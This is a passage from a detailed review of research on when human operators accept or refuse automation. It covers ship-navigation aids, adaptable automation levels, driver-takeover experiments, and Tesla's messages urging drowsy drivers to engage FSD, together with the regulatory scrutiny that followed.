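Three of the negative correlations came from an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. They are compatible with the close fit of Lee's model, because each operator can use the automation less as trust falls even if operators who trust it less use it more. For example, one operator's trust might fall from 8 to 6 and her use of automation from 40% to 20%, while another's trust falls from 5 to 3 and his use from 80% to 60%. Trust may therefore help to predict when a particular operator will refuse a warning, even if it doesn't help much to predict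 which operators refuse most.

Trust was somewhat more closely related to how much people watched the automation (an average correlation of −.31), though this comes from only two studies, with 35 and 6 people. Lee also found that operators looked more often at automation they didn't trust. Watching the machine takes less effort than turning it off, so it may be a more natural response to doubt.

#### Following good and bad advice about a ship

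The link was stronger in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). In the first of two experiments, 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An aid recommended a left or right turn, and the student had eight seconds to choose one. The aid was wrong on 4 of the 32 trials that needed a turn. Students knew the aid was imperfect, but not how often it erred.

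Trust and compliance correlated at .45, so rated trust explained about 20% (.45 squared) of the variation in compliance and left about 80% unexplained. Some of that 80% is probably noise, since trust was measured with a single question at the end of the session. In the second experiment, with 56 students, the correlations in the two groups were .59 and .67, which leave about 65% and 55% unexplained.

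In the first experiment, students followed 72% of the correct turn recommendations and 68% of the faulty ones, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. These percentages overstate the aid's influence, because a student who ignored it and turned the same way by chance still counted as complying.

A rough calculation can correct for this. Suppose students simply followed the aid on some trials and used their own judgement on the rest, always choosing between left and right. Their own choices would each match exactly one of the two recommendations, correct or faulty, so the two compliance rates should add up to 100% plus the share of trials on which they simply followed the aid. That share is 72 + 68 − 100 = 40%. On the other 60%, their own judgement would have been right only about 53% of the time, little better than chance.

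In the second experiment, the aid was wrong on a quarter of the trials that needed a turn, and students followed 75% of the correct recommendations and 57% of the faulty ones. Difficulty may explain part of this gap, because the faulty recommendations were concentrated in the harder problems, where students followed the aid less anyway (64% of the time, against 81% on the easiest). Showing half the students the aid's confidence in each recommendation made no reliable difference to their trust or compliance.

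In the first experiment, students followed 82% of correct advice to turn right but only 61% of correct advice to turn left. Trust can't explain the gap, because they used the same aid throughout and presumably trusted it equally. The gap arose because they had learned a navigation rule that favours turning right, to pass behind the other ship. A pilot might refuse a warning to switch to full automation for a similar reason, if trained or required to fly that part of the route by hand.

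### A model of how drivers weigh a car's suggestions

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate when people should follow a machine's advice, given what those people care about. The cars in the paper suggested a manoeuvre or a route and the driver decided, so following a suggestion didn't mean handing over control. But the method could also apply to warnings to switch to full automation.

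First, 315 people rated from −10 to 10 how much they would gain or lose from each combination of suggestion and decision if the car's suggestions were always right. One task was to decide whether to avoid a vehicle that might be coming at an intersection. Avoiding it could prevent a crash, and not avoiding it would save time if no vehicle was coming.

| Driver's decision | Car suggests avoiding | Car suggests not avoiding |
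|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Don't avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

For a car that is sometimes wrong, the model takes an average of the two ratings in a row:

expected gain = accuracy × rating for the actual suggestion + (1 − accuracy) × rating for the opposite suggestion

If a car that is right 60% of the time suggests not avoiding the other vehicle, following the suggestion is worth 0.6 × 2.77 + 0.4 × (−3.96) = 0.08 and rejecting it is worth 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 5.57 = 2.38, so the driver should reject it. At 90% accuracy, following is worth 2.10 and rejecting 0.78, so the driver should follow it. The break-even accuracy is about 79%. For a suggestion to avoid the other vehicle, it is only about 21%, because needless caution does so little harm. A driver should therefore accept advice to avoid much more readily than advice not to, even with the same trust in the car.

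In a second study, 54 people made such decisions in a simulator, with no time limit and with cars that announced an accuracy of 60%, 90% or 99%. On average, the gain from their decisions was 15% below the best possible. They followed suggestions more often when the car was more accurate, but always less often than its stated accuracy. Judged by that stated accuracy, drivers should follow every suggestion at 90% and 99%, so each refusal looks like a mistake.

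Some of these refusals may not have been mistakes, because Zhang and colleagues used the average ratings of participants in the first study to calculate the gains. A driver who cared more than average about saving time, or who didn't believe the stated accuracy, would be acting sensibly but look irrational by this measure.

In a third study, time pressure made decisions worse. With cars that announced 90% accuracy, the shortfall was 24% when drivers had 2.5 seconds to decide, 38% with 1.5 seconds and 49% with half a second. Drivers in a hurry fell back on simple habits. They followed the car more in the collision task, and chose the cautious option more often when deciding whether to overtake or which route to take. An overloaded operator may likewise accept or refuse a switch warning without comparing the options. For many operators, the simplest habit is probably to keep control.

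Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an alert could help. They played three beeps before the car's suggestion on every trial, on no trials, or only when the model predicted a poor decision. Drivers achieved 79% of the best possible gain with the selective beeps, compared with 41% when the beeps sounded every time and 29% with no beeps. But only eight people took part, with 12 trials in each condition. They made about 4% more correct decisions with selective beeps than with constant ones, a difference of at most four decisions out of 96. This is very thin evidence for alerting people only when they are likely to choose badly.

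### How to tell the reasons apart

Once researchers have evidence that operators noticed the warning, the next step is to ask the operators to estimate how well they and the automation would each do. Comparing these estimates with the actual scores rules out some explanations, and changing one feature of the situation at a time can distinguish between the rest.

| Reason for keeping control | What the researcher should find | What should reduce refusals |
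|---|---|---|
| Missed the warning | No sign that the operator noticed it | A stronger signal |
| Better by hand | The operator's real score is higher, even after counting the other tasks | Better automation |
| Too little trust | The operator's estimate of the automation is too low | Seeing the automation's record |
| Too much self-confidence | The operator's estimate of his or her own score is too high | Seeing his or her own record |
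| Intent error | Correct estimates that favour the automation, and no other goal or fear that explains the refusal | A larger reward for the best result |
| Fear of a rare failure | Estimates that favour the automation on average, but a high estimate of the chance or cost of an accident | A lower cost for the same failure |
| Responsibility | Estimates that favour the automation, and more concern about blame | Someone else answering for the result |

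If the researcher asks for the estimates after an operator has refused to switch, the operator may adjust them to fit the refusal, as Patton's participants could have done. If the researcher asks just before a warning, the questions may prompt a comparison that the operator would not otherwise have made. It would be safer to ask at fixed points between warnings, and to skip the questions for some operators to check whether asking changes how often people switch.

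## Why operators tend to stay at the level of automation they are using

How readily operators follow a warning to switch probably depends partly on how often they change levels without one. In experiments on adaptable automation, operators could set the level whenever they liked, with no prompting, and they mostly picked one and stayed there. Because these experiments included no warnings, they can't provide an acceptance rate.

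### One favourite level

Sauer and Chavaillaz (2017), in *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation*, pooled five experiments in which 154 people ran a computer simulation of a complex work environment with up to six levels of automation. About 95% of them clearly preferred one level and used it more than half the time. Most people switched rarely, and usually by a small amount when they did. They strongly preferred intermediate levels to those near either end of the scale.

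To follow a warning to go straight to full automation, these operators would therefore have to do what they did least. An operator working at the third of six levels, for example, would have to switch, move up three levels at once and end up at the top of the scale. If the warning suggested the fourth level instead, she would have to change much less, though the switch would also free less of her attention.

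In another experiment, 40 people ran a simulated process control system with six levels of automation. They trained for three hours on a system that was 100% or 50% reliable, then worked for two and a half hours with one that was 100% or 60% reliable. Most didn't switch levels often. Most also chose a level that relieved them of the bulk of the work but left the decisions to them, although preferences varied a lot. The system's reliability during training made little difference. This experiment closely resembles the ones that Sauer and Chavaillaz pooled and may be one of them, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

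People don't always like the middle of the scale. In Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, 36 students judged whether lines on a screen and tones in their earphones were short or long. An aid that was right 90% of the time could help them, and they could choose among four levels:

1. The student did everything.
2. The student answered, saw the aid's answer and could then change his or her own.
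3. The student answered first for lines and tones on the left, and the aid answered first for those on the right.
4. The aid answered, and the student had three seconds to overrule it.

Students spent hardly any time at level 3, perhaps because it took extra effort to work out a strategy for it. People may choose a level for how it divides the work rather than for how much it automates. If so, an intermediate level that divides the work awkwardly could be as unpopular as full automation.

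Thropp and colleagues' summary statistics suggest that these students also tended to stay at one level. When they had to judge both lines and tones, they spent an average of 41% of the time at level 4, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. The maximum standard deviation for that average is 49 points, which would occur if every student spent either all of the time at level 4 or none of it. Most students must therefore have been fairly close to one of those extremes.

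Many of the students would have done better at a different level, even though Thropp and colleagues had told them to choose whatever levels would maximise their performance. The researchers measured how well students told short signals from long ones with d′, a score that is 0 for someone who is guessing. An aid that correctly identifies about 90% of each has a d′ of about 2.56. A student could have matched this by choosing level 4 and never overruling the aid. But when students judged lines and tones together, they averaged only 1.25 on the lines, even with the aid's help.

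In a second experiment, 32 other students had to stay at level 2 or level 4, and they generally did better than the students in the first experiment, who could choose their level. Thropp and colleagues suggest that managing the levels took effort, that students didn't recognise when they needed more help, or that they preferred a less effective way of working. However, students in the second experiment may have done better because they always had the aid, which those in the first could work without, and not because they were spared the choice.

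### Having the choice without using it

*Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design* (Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann, 2024) reports two online studies that tested 93 novices and 126 air traffic controllers using the same two tasks. Some participants had automation that helped analyse information, some had automation that helped make decisions, and the rest could switch between the two. Those who could switch rarely did, but having the option could still make them feel more autonomous. It also led to high satisfaction and didn't harm performance or increase workload. The results were similar for novices and controllers, so inexperience probably doesn't explain why people switch so little.

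An operator who almost never changes the level of automation may still value being able to. This is a reason to be careful with automatic switching, which overcomes the habit of staying at one level but takes away the operator's choice.

But having the choice doesn't guarantee good performance. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015), 16 employees of Idaho National Laboratory each spent about ten hours running a simulated chemical plant. Water flowed from a heater tank to a storage tank and then to two mixing tanks, where the operator added a chemical. The operator had to keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within range.

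Each operator used four modes. In manual mode, the operator did everything. In intermediate mode, the system suggested a correction when something was about to go out of range, and the operator confirmed or dismissed it. In adaptable mode, the operator could set each of the four tanks to manual or automatic, but could automate a tank only if the tanks before it were automatic too. In automatic mode, the system ran the whole plant unless the operator stepped in.

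The table gives the average number of seconds per minute that something was out of range. The first three columns cover the minutes before, during and after a change in a customer's order, which was part of normal operation.

| Mode | Before a change | During a change | After a change | After a pump fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
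| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

In normal running, adaptable mode was nearly as good as automatic. After a fault, it was worse than both manual and intermediate, although Le Blanc and colleagues had expected it to beat intermediate. (The manual figure after a fault may be a little flattering. Faults began only when everything was in range, so operators in manual mode, who were out of range most often, met faults only at their better moments.)

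Le Blanc and colleagues don't report how operators set the four tanks in adaptable mode, but the effects of the faults give some indication. Every fault affected a pump that fed one of the mixing tanks. Operators who kept both mixing tanks in manual should have coped about as well as they did in manual mode. But things were out of range for twice as long as in manual mode, so many operators had probably automated at least one mixing tank. To do that, they must have automated the heater and storage tanks as well. Alternatively, they may have kept the mixing tanks in manual but paid less attention to them.

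If the first explanation is right, people who avoid the highest level on a single scale of automation will still hand over whole tasks one at a time. They might therefore be more willing to follow a warning like the Army aviators' red switch, which applies to only one task, than a warning to automate the whole job.

The Idaho operators seemed to like adaptable mode. They rated it the most stable and least complex of the four modes, although on a separate workload questionnaire they reported the lowest demands in automatic mode. They also reported no significant difference in their own performance between modes, but during normal running they had done much worse when operating manually. Operators who can't tell that another mode works better have little reason to switch to it.

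### Drifting into always or never

People can also settle into a fixed way of responding to a machine's advice. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 university students 100 ten-second trials in which they kept a drifting circle on target and looked for a person in four photographs. They could see only one task at a time. An aid announced "danger" or "safe", and the student could either trust it or switch displays to check the photographs. The aid was right on 70% of "danger" alerts and 84% of "safe" messages, but students had to work this out from the feedback after each trial.

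| Students who, without checking, | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| followed over 90% of "danger" alerts | 4 | 16 |
| followed under 10% of "danger" alerts | 19 | 15 |
| accepted over 90% of "safe" messages | 8 | 20 |
| accepted under 10% of "safe" messages | 9 | 6 |

By the end, about three quarters of the students were at one extreme or the other in how they responded to "danger" alerts. Schuler and Yang describe the low extreme as disuse, but this may be unfair to some students, because a student who checked the photographs after every alert and then agreed with the aid would also have followed 0% of alerts without checking.

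The table doesn't show whether students who reached an extreme stayed there, but the numbers who joined and left each group can be calculated from Schuler and Yang's results on McNemar's test, which depends only on those two counts. Between the first and last quarters of the experiment, 14 students joined the group that nearly always followed "danger" alerts and 2 left it. For "safe" messages, 12 joined the group that nearly always accepted them and nobody left. The habit of checking "danger" alerts was easier to break. Of the 19 students who at first hardly ever followed one without checking, 8 had left that group by the end, while 4 others had joined it.

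The scoring helps explain why students stopped checking. A correct answer about the photographs was worth at most 5 points, so perfect checking could add, on average, no more than 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points after a "danger" alert and 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 points after a "safe" message. Tracking was worth up to 10 points per trial, and students couldn't see the circle while they checked. Anyone who lost more than a point or so of tracking by looking away was better off trusting the aid, especially after a "safe" message. Over the experiment, the average tracking score per quarter rose from 156 to 202, while the photograph score barely fell, from 102 to 99. Some of the improvement in tracking probably came from practice.

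A larger follow-up supports the idea that students were learning what worked. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) tested five groups of 25 people with aids of different accuracy. Participants adjusted to how often each kind of message was right, and their behaviour moved towards the strategy Schuler had calculated to be best. They gave up some accuracy on the photographs to pay more attention to tracking.

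Those participants could learn because feedback showed them when the aid was right. An operator who stays in manual control gets no such feedback, so he may settle just as firmly on the worse option.

### Possible reasons for staying

The simplest explanation is that switching takes effort, because the operator has to think about the levels, choose one and get used to a new division of work. But effort can't be the only reason, because people sometimes switch anyway. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) first required participants to use an aid heavily while they tracked the movements of ships. When participants could choose, they used it less than they had been required to, although they still did better than on trials without it. People also change when the work becomes much harder, as participants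 did in Patton's earlier experiment when the number of ships rose from 2 to 15. Effort alone doesn't explain the preference for intermediate levels either, unless people started there.

Operators may also stay at their current level because it works well enough. *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021) describes participants who accepted the first obvious solution that met some minimum standard. It also reports that people stopped using the automation when it failed, was slow or didn't do what they expected, which fits this explanation. The 40-person experiment fits it less well, because switching was uncommon even though an unreliable system made performance worse. Those operators may have believed no other level would help.

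The reason people give most clearly is that they want to keep authority. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), people with limited use of their arms rated how much automation they wanted in a robot, from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels, because participants wanted to stay independent of technical devices. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), car users choosing levels of automation for various functions most often picked no support (575 choices) or a system that acts only with their approval (534). Air traffic controllers seem to feel similarly. According to Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), Rieth found that control over decisions was one of the three things that mattered most to them at work. They were more likely to feel they had lost that control when automation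 moved from handling information to making decisions.

People's stated preferences may differ from what they do under pressure, and a preference for moderate automation needn't come from a wish for authority. The clinicians in *Understanding Clinician Perceptions of GenAI* preferred medium automation for every documentation task they considered, but they also judged each step up in automation to be less safe, so their preference may have come only from worry about errors.

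Operators may also be afraid of losing track of what is going on. In the Idaho results, values stayed out of range nearly three times as long after a fault in automatic mode as in manual, which suggests that this fear would be reasonable. But Le Blanc and colleagues found that operators remembered recent events almost equally well in all modes (between 5.73 and 5.81 out of 6), and they didn't ask whether anyone avoided automation for this reason.

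These studies rule out effort as the whole explanation. They can't separate the wish for authority from the fear of losing track, because the highest levels of automation usually take decisions away from operators and also give them less reason to follow events. A researcher could separate the two by offering one mode in which the machine acts alone but shows every step, and another in which it needs the operator's approval but shows very little. Operators who mainly want authority should prefer the mode that needs their approval, and those who mainly fear losing track should prefer the one that shows every step.

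Operators also stay at a level simply because they never think about switching. Beck and colleagues would call this a recognition error, and it is the one cause that a noticed warning should remove almost completely. That may be why Montgomery's students had their gauges automated for nearly twice as long when a tone prompted them. An operator who rarely switches unprompted could still follow most warnings.

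The carry-over between trials in Lee's pasteurisation plant suggests that the tendency to stay at the same level of automation may even help once an operator has followed a warning. The habit that makes her slow to hand over a task can also make her slow to take it back, which helps while the workload stays high but does harm if the automation then fails.

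## Warnings that ask tired or distracted drivers to hand over control

Since 2025, some Tesla cars that detect a driver is drowsy or drifting out of the lane have displayed a message suggesting that the driver turn on the company's driving system. Members of the public now receive switch warnings outside the laboratory. An Army aviator who sees a red switch is busy but alert, while a driver who is falling asleep may miss the message, misunderstand it or accept it without much thought.

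The most direct test would be to advise drowsy or distracted drivers to hand over control and count how many do. Two kinds of experiment come close, but neither can provide an acceptance rate. In one, alert drivers could turn automation on whenever they liked. In the other, the car took over from distracted drivers without prompting them first.

### Alert drivers with a free choice

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025), 16 people drove through a simulated city with several construction zones. They began by driving manually. The car then notified them that its automation was available, and from then on they could turn it on or off as they pleased. The notification did not recommend using the automation, and the drivers had no other task to distract them.

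During the drive, they rated their trust in the automation, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100. Jeevanandam and Jain used the ratings to build a model of each driver. In the model, a driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal limit, if perceived risk is below one, or if workload is above one. Each of the three changes from second to second. For perceived risk, the rule is

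next risk = carry-over × current risk + effect of construction zone + constant

Suppose the carry-over is 0.9, a construction zone adds 4 and the constant is 3 (all invented figures). On an ordinary road, perceived risk settles at 30. In a construction zone, it climbs towards 70 and passes 50 after seven seconds. A driver whose limit is 50 would then turn the automation off, unless they left it on because of high trust or a heavy workload. A switch warning triggered by the difficult road would arrive just as this driver became less willing to follow it.

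For most of the 16 drivers, trust, perceived risk or both accounted for the switches in the model, while workload did so for only one. Jeevanandam and Jain think this is because watching the automation wasn't demanding enough, so drivers who are distracted might behave differently. They also tested each model on the same drive they had fitted it to. Because the ratings were still settling soon after the prompt, they left that period out, so the model doesn't show how drivers responded to the prompt itself.

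### Taking over the steering without asking

A driver who is looking away from the road may not see a warning on the dashboard. Automatic switching avoids this problem because the driver doesn't have to notice or decide anything. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested automatic switching with 31 drivers in a simple simulator. The car kept to 70 km/h by itself, so the drivers only had to steer. Six times in each drive of nearly six minutes, a beep told them to change a CD in a player beside the wheel, which they couldn't do without looking at it.

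Every driver tried three conditions. In the manual condition, they steered throughout. In the backup condition, they steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. Automated steering then took over and gave control back once they had looked at the screen for a total of 4.5 seconds. The forced condition reversed this: the automation steered while drivers were attentive and gave them control when they looked away. This resembles cars that switch off their automation when the driver stops paying attention.

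The table gives the result for the typical (median) driver, except in the first and last rows.

| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with automated steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from the lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, only while the driver was steering | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Greatest distance from the lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
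| Score on the CD task, out of 10 | 8.50 | 9.00 | 8.67 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane is probably the best guide to safety. The lane was 5 metres wide, so an error of 2.49 metres put the middle of the car at the edge of the lane. The backup prevented many of these large errors, but this was almost inevitable because the automation never failed and the road was empty.

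Drivers also steered more accurately by hand in the backup condition. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that drivers felt more at ease, or that they benefited from getting the car back in the middle of the lane. A simpler explanation is that the manual figure includes the moments when drivers were changing CDs, while the backup figure leaves out most of those moments because the automation was steering then. The average could therefore have improved even if drivers steered no better than before.

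Twenty-two of the 31 drivers preferred the backup, which suggests that many people don't mind a car taking over while they are distracted. But this car had just let the drivers change CDs without worrying about the road, and they looked away more than in the manual condition. Three drivers said they would rather change control themselves.

#### A backup that also checks the road

A car that takes over whenever the driver looks away will often do so on a clear, straight road, where the driver may see no need for it. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tried to reduce these apparent false alarms with a second type of backup, which took over only if the driver was looking away and the car was about to leave the road or hit something. Both types steered to the middle of the lane and gradually slowed the car.

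The 91 participants, all students, drove for less than three minutes while answering number questions on a laptop. Some had one of the two backups, some supervised a car that drove itself, and some had no automation. A fallen tree and later a stalled motorcycle appeared in the road.

| | Backup checks eyes only | Backup checks eyes and road |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time automated | 56% | 17% |
| Share of time partly off the road | 3% | 4% |
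| Distance covered | 1,937 m | 2,471 m |
| Satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Collisions with the two obstacles | 12 of 52 | 33 of 50 |

Students were more satisfied with the backup that checked the road, probably because it slowed them down less. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that it was just as safe as the other backup, since the cars spent about as little time off the road and the students felt equally safe. They also write that the backups significantly reduced time off the road compared with driving without automation (4% with a backup, 7% without automation), but their test gives p = .068 for that difference, which is above the usual .05 threshold for significance.

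The collisions make the conclusion about safety hard to accept. Students driving without automation had no collisions in 24 encounters with the two obstacles. Cabrall and colleagues attributed 18 of the 45 collisions with the backups to malfunctions, and 19 to drivers who were trying to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back. Those 19 weren't caused by complacency, but they are evidence against a backup that drivers can't override.

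A software error made this worse by requiring drivers to look at the road for four seconds, instead of two, before they regained control. The tree appeared about five seconds ahead, so a driver who looked up immediately would have had roughly one second left to steer around it. The automation was still in control in 17 of the 20 cases where students with the road-checking backup hit the tree. A version that returned control as soon as the driver turned the wheel might have done much better.

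The experiment also tested whether drivers should be told when a backup takes over. Half of the students with a backup saw a label on the dashboard when it took over, while the rest saw nothing and believed that they were driving an ordinary car. Hiding the backup was meant to keep drivers from becoming careless because of it. But students who saw the label looked away no more than the others (53% of the time, against 55%), and hiding the backup had no clear effect on safety. Three minutes is too short for most people to learn to depend on a backup. It would also be hard to hide a backup from people who own the car.

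### Tesla's messages

Tesla's messages let the driver decide whether to switch to automation. Its earlier drowsiness warning, which Morris (2023) described when it was new, didn't recommend automation. The car used a cabin camera to look for yawns and rapid blinks, combined these with signs from the person's driving, and sounded an alert that owners could turn off. In one version of the manual, Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, the alert reads "Take a break" and appears only above 65 km/h, after at least ten minutes of driving, and when the car isn't driving itself.

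CleanTechnica (2025), citing a post by a user who had examined the software, reported that a September 2025 Tesla update added two messages. Drivers whose car drifted in its lane would see "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused," and those who showed signs of sleepiness would see "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD."

Full Self-Driving (FSD), now sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), fully automates steering, braking and acceleration. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to step in, so despite its name, FSD does not fully automate driving.

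The messages seem to have stayed in use. A year later, Electrek described the drowsiness message as one that Tesla vehicles display, although it was reporting on a politician's letter and may not have checked this in a car. The "Take a break" wording suggests that the message varies between countries or software versions.

None of these reports gives the number of drivers who turned FSD on after a message. Tesla could probably work this out if its cars record both the messages and the changes of driving mode. Nobody outside the company can tell whether drivers follow the advice, ignore it or pull over.

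### Whether a drowsy driver should accept

The main objection to the drowsiness message is that it offers FSD, which needs an attentive driver, when the car has detected that the driver may not be attentive. Switching to FSD changes what the driver has to pay attention to, but the driver still has to pay attention.

In 2025, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), objected to the promotion of FSD to drivers who are drowsy or otherwise impaired. Tanya Topka, who directs its Office of Defects Investigation, told Tesla in an email that this promotion contradicted Tesla's manuals, encouraged drivers to rely on the system too much and implied that it could operate safely without constant supervision. She asked whether Tesla still stood by its instruction that drivers remain attentive at all times. She offered a meeting as an alternative to a written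 answer, so Tesla may never have replied in writing.

Whether accepting makes a drowsy driver safer depends on how often the automation makes a dangerous error and how often the driver fails to correct it:

crash rate with automation = rate of dangerous errors × share that the driver misses

As an invented example, suppose that a drowsy person driving by hand would crash once in 1,000 hours, that an alert supervisor misses 1% of the automation's errors, and that a drowsy supervisor misses 20%.

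| Automation makes a dangerous error | Crashes with an alert supervisor | Crashes with a drowsy supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 500 hours |
| Once in 1,000 hours | Once in 100,000 hours | Once in 5,000 hours |

In the first row, accepting doubles the drowsy driver's risk, while in the second it cuts it to a fifth. Crash records from alert drivers can't show which row is closer to the truth, because the automation in the first row also looks very safe when an alert driver supervises it.

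Supervising may also make the driver less attentive. In the 2020 experiment by Cabrall and colleagues, students who supervised a self-driving car looked away about 75% of the time, compared with 53% for those who drove without automation. Of the 13 who supervised with their hands off the wheel, 10 did nothing about the fallen tree. They were distracted by a laptop rather than sleepy, but drowsy supervisors could easily do as badly. Too little work can also be associated with fatigue, according to the 2018 study.

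Lawyers make a similar point about older drivers in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Slow reactions or poor eyesight may make people want a car that drives itself, but they also make it harder to supervise one.

#### The case for the messages

Tesla argues publicly that automation doesn't share the driver's weakness. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a line from a company post, "A computer can never get sleepy". Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that Tesla's leaders have also cited statistics that they say show FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Researchers told Reuters that Tesla's comparison exaggerates the system's safety. Even a fair comparison would average over all drivers who use FSD, most of whom are presumably alert, so it wouldn't show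 how safe the system is with a tired driver.

A better argument is that FSD would usually keep steering through a short lapse, such as a driver nodding off for two seconds, whereas nothing may keep the car in its lane if the person is driving by hand. The 2018 backup experiment supports this, at least for distracted drivers and automation that never fails. FSD could well be the safer way to reach a stopping place a few minutes away.

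But the drowsiness message doesn't mention stopping. A driver who accepts it may feel able to continue for another two hours, and would then be worse off than one who had taken a break. A message that recommended FSD only as far as the next exit would keep most of the benefit and avoid some of this danger.

The lane-drift message is easier to defend. A driver who drifted while adjusting the radio can look up and supervise properly, while a sleepy driver can't become alert just by deciding to. The car may not always be able to distinguish the two, though, because drowsy drivers also drift out of their lanes.

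### Sleeping drivers and the letter of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, about Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from the congressman's office, quotes much of the letter. Krishnamoorthi cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos, 17 of them posted in 2026. He accepted that suggesting Full Self-Driving (FSD) to an alert driver after a momentary drift "is one thing", but wrote that encouraging a drowsy driver to use it raises "a fundamentally different safety question".

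Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had assessed how well Tesla's cabin camera detects inattention, including when drivers wear sunglasses or cover the lens, and what findings would justify a recall. He wanted an answer by 30 September. Tesla, the transport department and NHTSA did not immediately comment, according to Shepardson (2026), in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*.

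NHTSA was already investigating FSD, but mainly because of crashes in glare, fog and dust. In a July 2026 information request, the agency also asked Tesla how the company keeps drivers engaged and what forms of misuse it had considered. It asked Tesla to explain several public statements, including the line about computers never getting sleepy. It also listed a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, sharing a video in which a driver using FSD says he thinks he could take a nap. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer several of the questions, including one about its alerts and any human factors research behind them. That question covered alerts about poor visibility, so Tesla could answer it fully without mentioning drowsiness.

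The videos show people who appear to be asleep while the car is moving, but not why or when they turned the system on, so they don't show that Tesla's messages led anyone to fall asleep. Some may have turned it on while awake and dozed off later. Others sleep deliberately. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that one owner told NBC News he sleeps while FSD is running, and that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved. The other 26 videos date from before 2026, so some may be older than the messages.

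Tesla could test the effect by randomly assigning drowsy drivers to see either "Take a break" or the FSD message. It could compare how many in each group turned FSD on, how many stopped to rest, and how many had their eyes closed ten minutes later.
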